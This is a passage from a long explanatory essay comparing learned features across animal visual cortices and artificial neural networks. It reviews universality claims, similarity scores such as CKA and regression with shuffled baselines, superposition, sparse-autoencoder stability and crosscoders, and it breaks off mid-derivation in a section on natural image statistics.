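# When learned features recur across brains and artificial networks, and when they diverge

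## What a feature is and what it means for one to recur

Animal brains and artificial neural networks both pass information through many small units, and many of these units respond to a particular property of the input, such as an edge at a certain angle or a patch of fur. Researchers call such a property a feature. Otherwise very different systems often have units for the same features, while some fairly closely related systems differ. Neuroscientists have long compared features across species, and researchers who study the internals of artificial networks now compare them across models.

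A cat, a grey squirrel and a turtle can all see the edge of a rock, but their visual cortices differ. In the cat, neurons that respond to edges form an orderly map across the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical stage of vision in mammals). Cells that prefer the same angle sit together, and the groups run in order around points called pinwheels. The squirrel has the same kind of cell in V1, but cells with different preferred angles are mixed together in a "salt-and-pepper" layout. Ibbotson and Jung (2020), in *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex*, review both arrangements and find no agreed explanation for the difference. The turtle differs from both mammals in what its cortical cells respond to, since nobody has found edge-tuned cells in its visual cortex. Becker, Leberstein and Shein-Idelson (2025), in *View-invariant representations in ancestral cortex*, cite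 recordings from anaesthetised turtles in which the cortical cells showed no tuning to angle.

### Neurons, units and directions

A neuron receives signals from other neurons and, if they excite it enough, sends out brief electrical pulses. Experimenters count the pulses, or track them indirectly with fluorescent dyes, and call the result the cell's response. A visual neuron typically responds to light from only one region of the visual field, its receptive field. The neuron's tuning is how its response changes as one property of the stimulus varies. A cell tuned to edges responds most strongly at one angle and less on either side of it. The possible angles cover 180 degrees, because rotating an edge by half a circle leaves its angle unchanged.

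In mammals, the output cells of the retina send fibres to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and the thalamus sends fibres on to V1. Each V1 neuron receives input from a bundle of these thalamic fibres, which shape its receptive field. Neighbouring cells in V1 respond to neighbouring points of the visual field. According to Ibbotson and Jung, this arrangement, called retinotopy, holds in every mammal studied. The turtle's visual cortex also receives direct input from a retinotopic part of the thalamus, yet Becker and colleagues describe its cells as lacking defined receptive fields. Evidently, a similar route from eye to cortex doesn't guarantee similar tuning.

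An artificial network has units in place of cells, and a unit's response is simply a number. In a common design, unit j computes

a_j = max(0, Σ_i w_ji x_i + b_j)

where the x_i are the responses of units in the layer before, the weights w_ji set how strongly each of those excites or inhibits unit j, and b_j is a constant. The max turns negative totals into zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants a little at a time until the network does its task well. Convolutional networks, a design made for images, apply the same weights at every position in the picture. They therefore have a form of retinotopy from the start, with no need to learn it.

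In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied one such network, InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into categories. In an early layer they found units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. These curve detectors form a family whose preferred orientations cover the full circle. Rotating a picture that excites one detector weakens its response and strengthens the next one's. Each detector responds this way because it receives positive weights, arranged along the shape of its curve, from simpler detectors with a similar orientation, and negative weights from detectors facing the opposite way. When the team set the weights by hand to follow this pattern, the resulting units behaved much like the trained ones.

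Other units respond to seemingly unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The same network has a dedicated car detector in one layer, but the next layer spreads the car signal over units that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suspect that it lets the network use fewer units. An n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular, and the network can tell cars and dogs apart as long as they don't appear together.

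This is why they define features by directions rather than by single units. Choose a number v_i for each unit in a layer and add up

f = Σ_i v_i a_i

If f is high when the picture contains a car and low otherwise, then the direction v represents cars, even if no single unit does. A single unit is the special case in which one v_i is 1 and the rest are 0. Researchers often find such directions with sparse autoencoders, networks that express another network's activity using a few entries from a large dictionary of directions.

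### The universality claim of 2020

*Zoom In* made three claims, which it labelled speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks; weights join features into circuits that a person can read as algorithms; and "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The last claim, universality, had the least evidence, which the paper called anecdotal. Curve detectors and one other kind of unit had appeared in four image networks of different design, and a couple of low-level features had also appeared in models trained on photographs from Places365 instead of ImageNet.

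Olah and colleagues also warned that a strong correlation between units in two networks doesn't establish that they share a feature. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, would respond to many of the same pictures. They wrote that a proper test would involve first working out what several features are and then finding the same features in many models. For circuits, it would also require showing that the weights between the features match.

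Whether features recur matters in practice for interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside trained networks. The work is slow, and Olah and colleagues mention thousands of hours spent on individual neurons. If features recur, findings from one model help researchers understand the next, and they could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If features don't recur, researchers have to start again with each model. Olah and colleagues compare this to a world in which every species has an unrelated anatomy, where hardly anyone would study animals other than humans and a few domestic ones. They thought the study of circuits would continue in that case, but would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models.

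Evidence since then is mixed. *Natural Abstractions* collects examples of networks whose internal activity researchers could line up, and of networks with identical designs that learned different things. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, a more recent study of pairs of large vision models, found that a few hundred shared features per pair are enough to produce 89–98% of the classification accuracy of the full circuits in both models. This is better evidence than a set of similar-looking units because it ties the shared features to what the models do. The models could still have other ways of reaching the same answers that don't use shared features.

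The most daring part of the 2020 essay was the idea that artificial networks could predict a feature that biologists then found in a brain. Olah and colleagues argued that this would be extremely strong evidence for universality, and some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate. These units, which the team had found in artificial networks, respond when one side of the receptive field contains fine detail and the other side only coarse, blurry patterns, which would help to find the boundary of an object against an out-of-focus background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a follow-up article, reports fifteen of them in one layer of InceptionV1 and says that nobody would have expected them beforehand, whereas biologists already knew of curve detectors in animals.

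Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported something very like them in mice, in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They recorded V1 neurons while mice looked at 5,100 photographs. Overnight they trained a network to predict each cell's responses and used it to generate images that excited the cell strongly while differing from one another as much as possible. The next day they showed these images to the same mice, and the cells responded roughly as the network had predicted. Many cells had a two-part receptive field and responded strongly when one part contained a fixed pattern and the other contained any crop from a particular texture. In about 77% of the neurons analysed, the texture part was tuned to finer detail than the fixed part.

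Ding and colleagues themselves draw the parallel with high-low frequency detectors, but the parallel is in tuning, and they did not run the same test on mouse cells and artificial units. The mouse cells' tolerance for shifts in one half of the receptive field also goes beyond the 2020 description. Still, the finding is close to the kind of discovery hoped for in the essay, and it is harder to dismiss than another edge detector.

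### Shared principles, local details

In *Neuroscience and Natural Abstractions*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, Jan applies the universality claim to biology as a whole. Jan notes that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to stimuli at particular angles. Jan adds that many neural phenomena are optimal solutions to the task at hand, and that artificial networks approaching human performance develop representations similar to those in brains. But brains also differ. Only some mammals have pinwheels, and reptiles have a three-layered cortex where mammals typically have six layers. Jan attributes such differences to anatomy, genetic lineage and ecology, and concludes that universality in biology means shared broad principles, not necessarily exact copies.

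Jan's list can include the turtle without contradicting the recordings from turtle cortex, because Jan never says that the tuned cells are in the cortex. They could be in the retina, for example. But the argument is almost too easy to accept, because any match between two animals can count as a principle and any mismatch as a detail unless someone says in advance what kind of likeness is at issue. There are at least four kinds, and one can be present without the others.

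A unit's **tuning** is what it responds to. Cats and squirrels both have cells tuned to the angle of an edge, and InceptionV1 and the mouse both seem to have units tuned to a change from coarse to fine detail.

**Layout** is where units with a given tuning sit. Pinwheels recur in cats, ferrets, tree shrews and primates, but not in the rodents and rabbits that researchers have imaged. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* reviews recent high-resolution recordings which show that close neighbours in rodent V1 tend to prefer similar angles, although no large-scale map exists. In most artificial networks, units with different preferred angles have no positions relative to one another until a researcher assigns them.

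An **algorithm** is the series of steps by which units produce a result. InceptionV1 has units that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The network processes left-facing and right-facing heads in separate pathways, which inhibit each other, and then joins the two. Olah and colleagues point out that it could have used a much cruder method, responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. On ordinary photographs, the two methods might produce units with nearly the same tuning, and we would have to examine the weights to tell them apart.

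In a brain, that kind of check requires data on both the wiring and the responses of the same cells. Ding and colleagues had both for 706 connected pairs of mouse neurons. The receiving cell tended to tolerate more variation in the image than the sending cell, as expected if the cortex builds tolerant cells from less tolerant ones. But the average increase on their index of tolerance was 0.16 for connected pairs and 0.14 for pairs that ran close together without connecting, and such a small difference is weak evidence for a shared algorithm.

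**Population geometry** describes which inputs produce similar activity across the whole set of units and which produce different activity. If r_i(s) is the response of unit i to stimulus s, the distance between two stimuli is

d(s, t) = √( Σ_i (r_i(s) − r_i(t))² )

Suppose two units respond to an edge at angle θ, measured from a baseline, with cos 2θ and sin 2θ. As the edge turns through 180 degrees, the pair of responses traces a circle once. The distance between the responses to edges at angles θ and φ is 2|sin(θ − φ)|, which is greatest when the edges are at right angles. Moving the cells around in the tissue doesn't change these distances, so a pinwheel layout and a salt-and-pepper layout could have the same response geometry. Rotating the axes, which replaces the two units with two mixtures of them, also keeps every distance the same, although each unit now prefers a different angle.

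A single unit can also respond similarly to inputs that the population distinguishes. Ding and colleagues took pairs of different images that their model predicted would both strongly excite a given mouse neuron. A simple classifier could tell which image the mouse was seeing from the activity of the surrounding population, with a median accuracy of 80%, against 50% for guessing.

### Inherited likeness and independent likeness

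Two animals can share a trait because both inherited it from a common ancestor, which biologists call homology, or because it arose independently in each lineage, which they call convergence. How much the similarity can prove depends on which of these produced it.

Suppose that nothing favours a certain solution and that a lineage would reach it by luck one time in ten. The probability that three lineages would all reach it independently by luck is one in a thousand, so if three do, one starts to suspect that something about the problem favours it. If the three inherited it from one ancestor, it had to arise only once, so the probability is still one in ten and the three species count as one observation. An inherited trait has at least survived, which suggests that it does no great harm, but it may have survived only because no better alternative was available. Only convergence shows that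 a solution is favoured, and even then the lineages may have been working with similar parts.

Mice, rats, squirrels and rabbits all lack pinwheels, but they may not be four independent cases. All four belong to Glires, which comprises rodents, rabbits and hares, so they may have inherited their shared layout from a single ancestor.

Homologous structures can have different tuning. Becker and colleagues treat the turtle's visual cortex as homologous to the mammalian neocortex, with a common ancestor some 320 million years ago, yet its cells are tuned quite differently. Similar tuning may also arise in structures that aren't homologous. The archerfish's main visual centre, the optic tectum, is homologous to the mammalian superior colliculus, where receptive fields are round. But *Coding Schemes in the Archerfish Optic Tectum* reports that some of the fish's cells have striped, Gabor-like receptive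 fields, like those of edge-tuned cells in V1. Studies of the tectum in amphibians, birds and reptiles describe round or elongated fields without stripes. The simplest reading is that archerfish and mammals acquired striped fields separately, in different parts of the brain, though the evidence comes from only a few species.

A brain region's role can also depend on how a species lives. The Transmitter's *Systems and circuit neuroscience need an evolutionary perspective* describes a midbrain region that regulates escape from threats in a species of deer mouse that lives among thick vegetation, but not in another that lives on open dunes, where freezing may be safer. Someone who had studied only one species could easily have mistaken a local adaptation for a general rule about mammals.

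### What counts as ancestry for a network

Artificial networks are seldom independent of each other. The clearest case of descent is a model that starts with a copy of another model's weights and is then trained further. Any features the two share may have come from the copied weights. Distillation, which trains a new network to reproduce an older one's outputs, copies no weights but can still pass on the older network's tendencies. Shared code is a weaker connection that gives two networks the same architecture and training procedure, much as related animals share a way of developing.

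Shared data works more like a shared environment. Two networks that learn edge detectors from the same photographs have each learned them independently, so their agreement is evidence, but perhaps only about those photographs. The distinction is less clear when a model's training data includes text that another model wrote. The 2020 evidence was better than it might look, because the switch from ImageNet to Places365 ruled out one particular set of pictures as the cause. The switch could not rule out the networks' shared convolutional design or their shared task of classifying photographs.

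A language model's lineage may strongly influence which algorithm it learns. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* traces how models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters from several families compare two numbers. Within the Qwen family, the circuit is much the same across sizes and versions of the architecture. A few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, write the relevant signal. In the other families, the information appears much earlier and is spread over many components. The models therefore behaved similarly but used different algorithms, and the differences fell between families. Inheritance would produce that pattern, but so would shared training data or a shared training recipe, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. Until someone separates them, several Qwen models with the same circuit are closer to one observation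 than to several.

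## How to tell whether two systems share a feature

To test whether two systems share a feature, researchers usually show both the same inputs, record the responses and compute a score for how similar they are. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, Alex Williams mentions a review that found well over 30 scoring methods in use. These methods can give conflicting results for the same pair of systems, because each is sensitive to some kinds of difference and not others.

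A made-up example illustrates the disagreements. Two networks, A and B, each have two units and receive the same four pictures. The table gives each unit's responses relative to its average.

| Picture | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur and wheels | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| Fur only | 1 | −1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Wheels only | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Neither | −1 | −1 | −1.4 | 0.2 |

In network A, a₁ responds to fur and a₂ to wheels. Network B mixes the two:

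b₁ = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂

b₂ = −0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂

This rotates the axes by about 53 degrees. It loses no information, because a₁ = 0.6b₁ − 0.8b₂ and a₂ = 0.8b₁ + 0.6b₂. A later layer could recover fur or wheels equally well from either network.

### Matching single units

The strictest method looks for a partner for each unit. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, tried it on four image networks that differed only in their random initial weights. For unit i of one network, with responses x_i, and unit j of another, with responses y_j, they computed the correlation over a large set of images:

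c_ij = mean[(x_i − mean x_i)(y_j − mean y_j)] / (σ_i σ_j)

Here σ is the standard deviation of a unit's responses. The correlation stays the same if a unit's responses all double or all rise by a constant. Renumbering the units doesn't change it either, but mixing them together does.

To match units across two networks, researchers can either pair each unit with the one in the other network that correlates best with it, even if several units get the same match, or find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. One-to-one pairing sometimes gives terrible matches, and Li and colleagues suggest a reason. If one network uses six units to cover the variety of human faces and the other uses five, the sixth has to be matched with an almost unrelated unit.

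In the example, the best one-to-one pairing matches a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, and each pair has a correlation of 0.6. Each unit therefore accounts for only 36% of its partner's variance, although the two networks hold exactly the same information. Correlations are even lower in larger networks. If each of 512 units in B were a random mixture of 512 uncorrelated units in A, a typical correlation between a unit in A and a unit in B would be about 1/√512, or 0.04.

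### Predicting one system from the other

Regression allows for mixing. Put A's responses into a matrix X, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and B's into a matrix Y. After subtracting each unit's average, find the weights W that make XW as close as possible to Y, and compute

R² = 1 − ‖Y − XW‖² / ‖Y‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. In the example W contains the numbers 0.6, 0.8 and −0.8, and R² is 1.

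Any rotation, stretching or other reversible linear mixing of the units in X leaves R² unchanged, but the score does depend on which system is used to predict the other. If network B lost its second unit, A would still predict b₁ perfectly, but b₁ alone would recover only half the variance in A. As Williams puts it, a high regression score means that one system contains the information needed to reconstruct the other, not that the two organise it in the same way.

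A regression can also fit well by accident. Three units and a constant are usually enough to reproduce any set of responses to four pictures. Researchers therefore fit the weights on some inputs and compute R² on others.

### Comparing whole populations

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) doesn't look for partners or fit weights. It compares the population geometry of the two systems. With the averages subtracted as before, the linear version is

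CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

and runs from 0 to 1. Rotating or reflecting either system's axes leaves it unchanged, as does multiplying all of a system's responses by the same number. Williams points out that representational similarity analysis, the usual tool in neuroscience, becomes formally equivalent to CKA once it includes a step that subtracts the mean.

Networks A and B have a CKA of 1. Now consider a third network, a copy of A in which the fur unit responds three times as strongly. Unit matching and regression both give the copy a perfect score against A, but its CKA with A is only 0.78, because fur now dominates the distances between pictures. So CKA, unlike unit matching, is unaffected by rotation, but it falls when one unit's responses are stretched, even though the regression score stays the same.

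A looser comparison uses nearest neighbours. For each input i, let N_X(i) be the k inputs that produce the most similar activity in one system, and N_Y(i) the same for the other. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap:

mKNN = (1/n) Σ_i |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

A nearest-neighbour score doesn't change as long as each input keeps the same neighbours, even if the whole space is bent. Two networks could both place dogs close to wolves and cars close to vans, and get a high score, even if the distance between dogs and cars differs between the networks.

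Neither population score identifies a feature. A CKA of 1 between A and B shows that their geometry is the same, but a researcher who wants to know whether B represents fur still has to find the direction for fur in B.

### Why every score needs a shuffled baseline

Even unrelated systems score above zero on average. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) calculates the scores to expect by chance. For mKNN, the average is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n the number of inputs, or about 1% with 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs. For CKA, it grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of units, as long as d is much smaller than n. Two tables of random numbers with as many units as inputs have a CKA of about 0.5, which someone who saw only the score could easily mistake for moderate agreement.

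The remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one system, so that its response to a dog sits beside the other system's response to, say, a teapot. Each system keeps its own statistics, but any real relation between them disappears. Gröger and colleagues repeat this 200 times and take a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. They then rescale the real score s, for a measure whose maximum is 1:

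s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. This adds another source of luck, because the highest score tends to rise with the number of comparisons. The shuffled version therefore has to include the same selection, with one shuffle applied to all the layers and the highest score taken again. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses this procedure and explains that a common shuffle preserves the relations between layers within each model. Both kinds of luck raise scores most for wide, deep networks, which matters for claims about scale.

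A score above the shuffled baseline shows only that some relation exists. Two networks that responded only to brightness would pass easily. A stricter control uses networks with random, untrained weights, because their activity still depends on the input. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) used this control for matching units between image networks and found that two random networks matched better than two trained ones at all but the narrowest widths.

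### Superposition

The example had one unit for each feature. In superposition, which Olah and colleagues suspected in InceptionV1, a network represents more features than it has units. In the simplest model,

y = Az

where z lists the strengths of n features, y the responses of m units, and m is smaller than n. Each column of A is the direction of one feature.

Three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, the activity is (1, 0). The dot products of this activity with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero leaves only the first feature. If all three features are present, they cancel, and the activity is the same as when none is present. The scheme therefore relies on features being sparse, meaning that few are present at once. In general,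 if k of n features are active, the number of units must be at least on the order of k ln(n/k).

This causes trouble for the scores. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, considered two networks that contain identical features but pack them into their units by different matrices, A_a and A_b. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, CKA then approaches

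tr(G_a G_b) / √(tr(G_a²) tr(G_b²)), with G = AᵀA

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Nothing in this expression refers to which features are present. If the two matrices are random and unrelated, it comes to about m/(m + n). Two networks that hold the same 1,000 features in 100 units each would get about 0.09, even with unlimited inputs. Two unrelated populations of 100 units would get about the same by luck on 1,000 inputs.

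Regression has the same problem, because no linear mixture of 100 units can undo the packing. In simulations, a pair of networks that shared only some of their features could even score higher than a pair that shared all of them, if the second pair packed its features more tightly. Assuming that two networks pack their features in unrelated ways is a worst case, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may share some of their packing. Still, a low CKA or regression score is poor evidence that two networks represent different things.

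### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. In the version that Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mainly use, it turns the activity x of a layer into a reconstruction x̂:

x̂ = D TopK(Ex + e) + d

The encoder matrix E has a row for each dictionary entry, and Ex + e gives each entry a number. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix D is one entry's direction in the layer's activity. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by its entry's number, then adds the results and a constant d to get x̂. Training adjusts E, e, D and d to reduce ‖x − x̂‖². An older design lets the number of nonzero entries vary. It sets negative numbers to zero and penalizes the sum of the rest (an L1 penalty) to keep most entries at zero. With either design, researchers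 then look at the inputs that activate an entry most and try to identify the feature it represents.

Liu and colleagues tested whether such dictionaries improve comparisons of real models. For most of the pairs and layers they tried in DINO and CLIP, two families of image models, one model's dictionary entries predicted the other model's activity better than the first model's raw units did. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports similar gains for regression between image networks, and between networks and brains. Liu and colleagues' result fits the theory, but they trained each encoder partly to reconstruct the other model's activity. An encoder trained this way, with twice as many entries as the model has units, would probably outperform plain regression whether or not superposition was involved.

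### Why crosscoders don't compare directions

Entries in two dictionaries from the same model can be matched by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. This doesn't make sense for dictionaries from different models, because the first unit of one model has no particular relation to the first unit of the other.

In the two invented networks, comparing directions by cosine wrongly matches fur in A with wheels in B. Fur has the direction (1, 0) in A and (0.6, −0.8) in B, and the cosine between them is 0.6. Wheels have the direction (0.8, 0.6) in B, which has a higher cosine, 0.8, with fur in A.

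Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a tool that avoids the problem, in what they called a preliminary note. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several models and gives every entry a separate direction in each. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, set out the steps. All the models receive the same input. Each model c has its own encoder, and the crosscoder adds the encoders' outputs together to get one shared list of entry strengths:

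f = max(0, Σ_c E_c x_c + e)

A separate decoder for each model then reconstructs that model's activity from the list:

x̂_c = D_c f + d_c

Training minimises the reconstruction errors plus a penalty:

Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖D_c,i‖

D_c,i is the direction of entry i in model c. The penalty makes long directions costly, so if an entry is no use for reconstructing one of the models, its direction there shrinks towards zero. The relative decoder norm compares the lengths for two models:

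ρ_i = ‖D_2,i‖ / (‖D_1,i‖ + ‖D_2,i‖)

If ρ is near 0, the entry is exclusive to the first model. If it is near 1, the entry is exclusive to the second, and if it is near 0.5, the models share it. An ideal crosscoder for A and B could have an entry for fur with the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, −0.8). Both directions have length 1, so ρ is 0.5 regardless of the angle between them.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out that the sorting takes place after training, and nothing in the standard method forces entries to be clearly shared or clearly exclusive. A common version of the method is also biased towards shared entries, according to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025). A long direction also doesn't prove that the model uses the feature. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated how much silencing each entry would change a model's choice between a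 correct and an incorrect verb form. They compared three stages in the training of Pythia-1B, a small open language model. For one entry, which responds to the fragment "man", about half of the total effect occurred at the first stage, 1% at the second and 46% at the third.

### The instrument's own noise

A dictionary is hard to use for comparing models if it comes out differently each time it is trained. Paulo and Belrose tested for this variation by training autoencoders on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the seed for the autoencoder's initial weights. They paired the entries one-to-one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted an entry as shared only if both pairings gave it the same match and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

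Two autoencoders trained from different seeds on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, shared only about 30% of their features when each had 131,000 entries. On Pythia-160M, a smaller model, autoencoders with 32,000 entries shared 42%. Training more autoencoders yielded counterparts for more entries, but only slowly. With nine seeds on the smaller model, about 35% of an autoencoder's entries still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another run responded to a few characters inside longer words.

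This weakens claims about models in a specific way. Suppose a researcher trains one autoencoder on each of two language models and finds that 30% of the entries match. Two autoencoders trained on a single model might do no better, so the models could have all, some or few of their features in common. The fair comparison is with a second autoencoder on the same model, matched by the same rule. If an entry is missing from a dictionary, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature. (Differences between seeds of the model itself are a separate matter, and come on top of this noise.)

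Using the same random seed for two autoencoders can also make their features easier to match. Paulo and Belrose learned that DeepMind had used a single seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection. They think another group's success in matching features between adjacent layers probably depended on that shared seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and counted how often each dictionary entry reappeared. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of runs. Around half of the entries reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The average is much higher than the earlier 30%, but the dictionary was an eighth of the size, the model was far smaller, and the matching rule was more lenient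 because it compared only decoder directions.

Silencing the stable entries damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than silencing four times as many unstable ones, which tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words.

The directions of the unstable entries lay mostly within a limited part of the activity space, and roughly the same part in every run. The autoencoders seem to have learned different axes for the same region, as networks A and B do with fur and wheels. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can happen, using synthetic data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, while entries for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. As the researchers acknowledge, this doesn't prove that every unstable entry in GPT-2 has the same origin.

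Other researchers have responded by trying to make the autoencoders more stable. In the tests on GPT-2, the older design with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable entries, but it reconstructed the activity less well. About 4% of entries were unstable in JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each entry, compared with 12% in a TopK autoencoder with the same reconstruction quality. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the entries from several runs, removed duplicates and used the ones that recurred most to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activity almost as well as usual. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead seeks stability by constraining the weights.

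The share of stable features also depends on the autoencoder's settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when the autoencoder kept 64 active at a time, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. In the same study, six statistics from a single training run largely predicted which features would be stable, so researchers may be able to identify doubtful features without training dozens of autoencoders.

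Paulo and Belrose themselves draw a different lesson, that we shouldn't expect a unique answer. They regard a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activity, one of many possible, and not as a list of what the model truly uses. On this view, two models can still share a feature in the sense that one decomposition works for both, which is what a crosscoder searches for. But it no longer makes sense to count the features in each model and work out the percentage in common. The results from GPT-2 suggest that this view is slightly too pessimistic, because entries that return in 95 out of 96 runs aren't arbitrary. For the other entries, it seems safer to compare the regions that groups of them span than to compare them individually.

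### Do features match up to a random rotation?

Jordan McCann, an independent researcher, argues more optimistically that different models learn the same features but express them in rotated axes. The argument appears in a LessWrong post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, and in the paper behind it, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026). McCann studied nine copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, each trained from a different seed, as well as a tiny network that keeps track of brackets. An autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activity very badly, and in most layers did worse than a constant guess. McCann then found the single rotation that best lined up the two sets of activity. With that rotation applied, the autoencoder explained 85–99% of the variance in the Pythia models.

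The rotations also looked random. By a standard measure, the distance between R and no rotation averaged 31.99, against an expected 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. This distance alone can't distinguish a random rotation from a renumbering of the units in which none keeps its place, which would also give exactly 32. But McCann separately ruled out renumbering and showed that R's rotation angles are distributed as in random rotations.

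Raw axes surely don't correspond between models, but there is much less evidence for the stronger claim that the features are the same. Reconstruction is too easy a test of that claim. In the bracket network, the autoencoder explained 94–98% of the variance in random noise that had the same averages and correlations as the real activity, and 98–99% in another network's activity after rotation. Aligning the overall shapes of the two networks' activity could therefore account for most of the recovery, whatever features the networks contain.

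A better test is whether the same entry responds to the same words in both models. On Pythia, the average correlation was close to zero before the rotation and only 0.25–0.44 after it, depending on the layer. The rotation finds some real similarity, but identical features should have given values near 1. In the bracket network, the weights also matched only partly. The importance of each component in one copy correlated at only 0.52–0.69 with its importance in another, so the copies could use different algorithms even when their activity matched well.

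The result that prompted the argument is also odd. McCann found that autoencoders trained on different Pythia models had closely matching decoder directions, with an average best cosine above 0.9 in the middle layers. Unrelated directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so if the models' axes differed by a random rotation, even the best match among several thousand candidates would rarely get much above 0.2. The autoencoders may have started from the same weights and barely changed during training. McCann trained them on about 65,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion. Repeating the experiment with different autoencoder seeds and much longer training would show whether this is the cause.

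The argument so far rests on one author's work with two kinds of small model. McCann invites others to test it on models with more than 10 billion parameters, and would abandon the argument if rotation failed to improve reconstruction there. But a rotation chosen to line up two sets of activity will almost always improve reconstruction. A more informative test would fit the rotation on one set of texts, then check on new texts whether matching entries respond to the same words.

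## Input statistics: why edge detectors turn up so widely

Few features are as widespread as edge tuning. Physiologists have found it in the visual cortex of every mammal they have examined, including marsupials, according to *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity* (2014). It also appears in the first layers of artificial image networks, which share no ancestry with mammals. All these systems take in images of the same kind of world, which partly explains why they share the feature.

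### Regularities in natural images

Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark. Each wave has a spatial frequency, the number of cycles that fit into a given width. In natural images, wave amplitude falls roughly as 1/f, where f is the spatial frequency, so power (amplitude squared) falls roughly as 1/f². Most of the variance therefore lies in coarse changes of brightness, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

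This fall in power has a curious consequence. Waves with frequencies between f and 2f occupy a ring in the two-dimensional plane of frequencies, and the total power in the ring is proportional to

∫ (1/u²) · 2πu du = 2π ln 2, taken from u = f to u = 2f

The result doesn't depend on f, so natural images have much the same statistics at every magnification. Tesileanu, Piasini and Balasubramanian (2022) point out in *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex* that this scale invariance makes measurements of image statistics largely independent of pixel size.

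Natural images also contain extended contours, because objects have outlines. To form a sharp edge, waves of many frequencies must line up so that they all rise at the same place. The power spectrum records each wave's strength but not its position, so it doesn't capture this alignment. Shifting each wave by a different random amount keeps the spectrum the same but turns the picture into cloudy noise.

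Correlations between pairs of pixels carry the same information as the power spectrum, so they also fail to capture edges. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, showed this with a picture of squiggly lines. They generated one image to match the statistics of all pairs of pixels within a radius of eight pixels, and another to match the statistics of 3 × 3 blocks. Only the second contained recognisable bits of line. Any two points lie on some line, so at least three are needed to show that a line is present.

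### Waves from one objective, edges from another

Principal components analysis looks for the patterns along which image patches vary most. If C is the table of covariances between pixels, the components are the solutions v of

Cv = μv

where μ is the variance along v. In natural scenes an edge can turn up anywhere, so the covariance of two pixels depends only on the separation d between them. Call it c(d), and try a wave, v(p) = e^(ikp), where p is position and k sets the wave's frequency and direction:

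Σ_q c(p − q) e^(ikq) = e^(ikp) Σ_d c(d) e^(−ikd) = P(k) e^(ikp)

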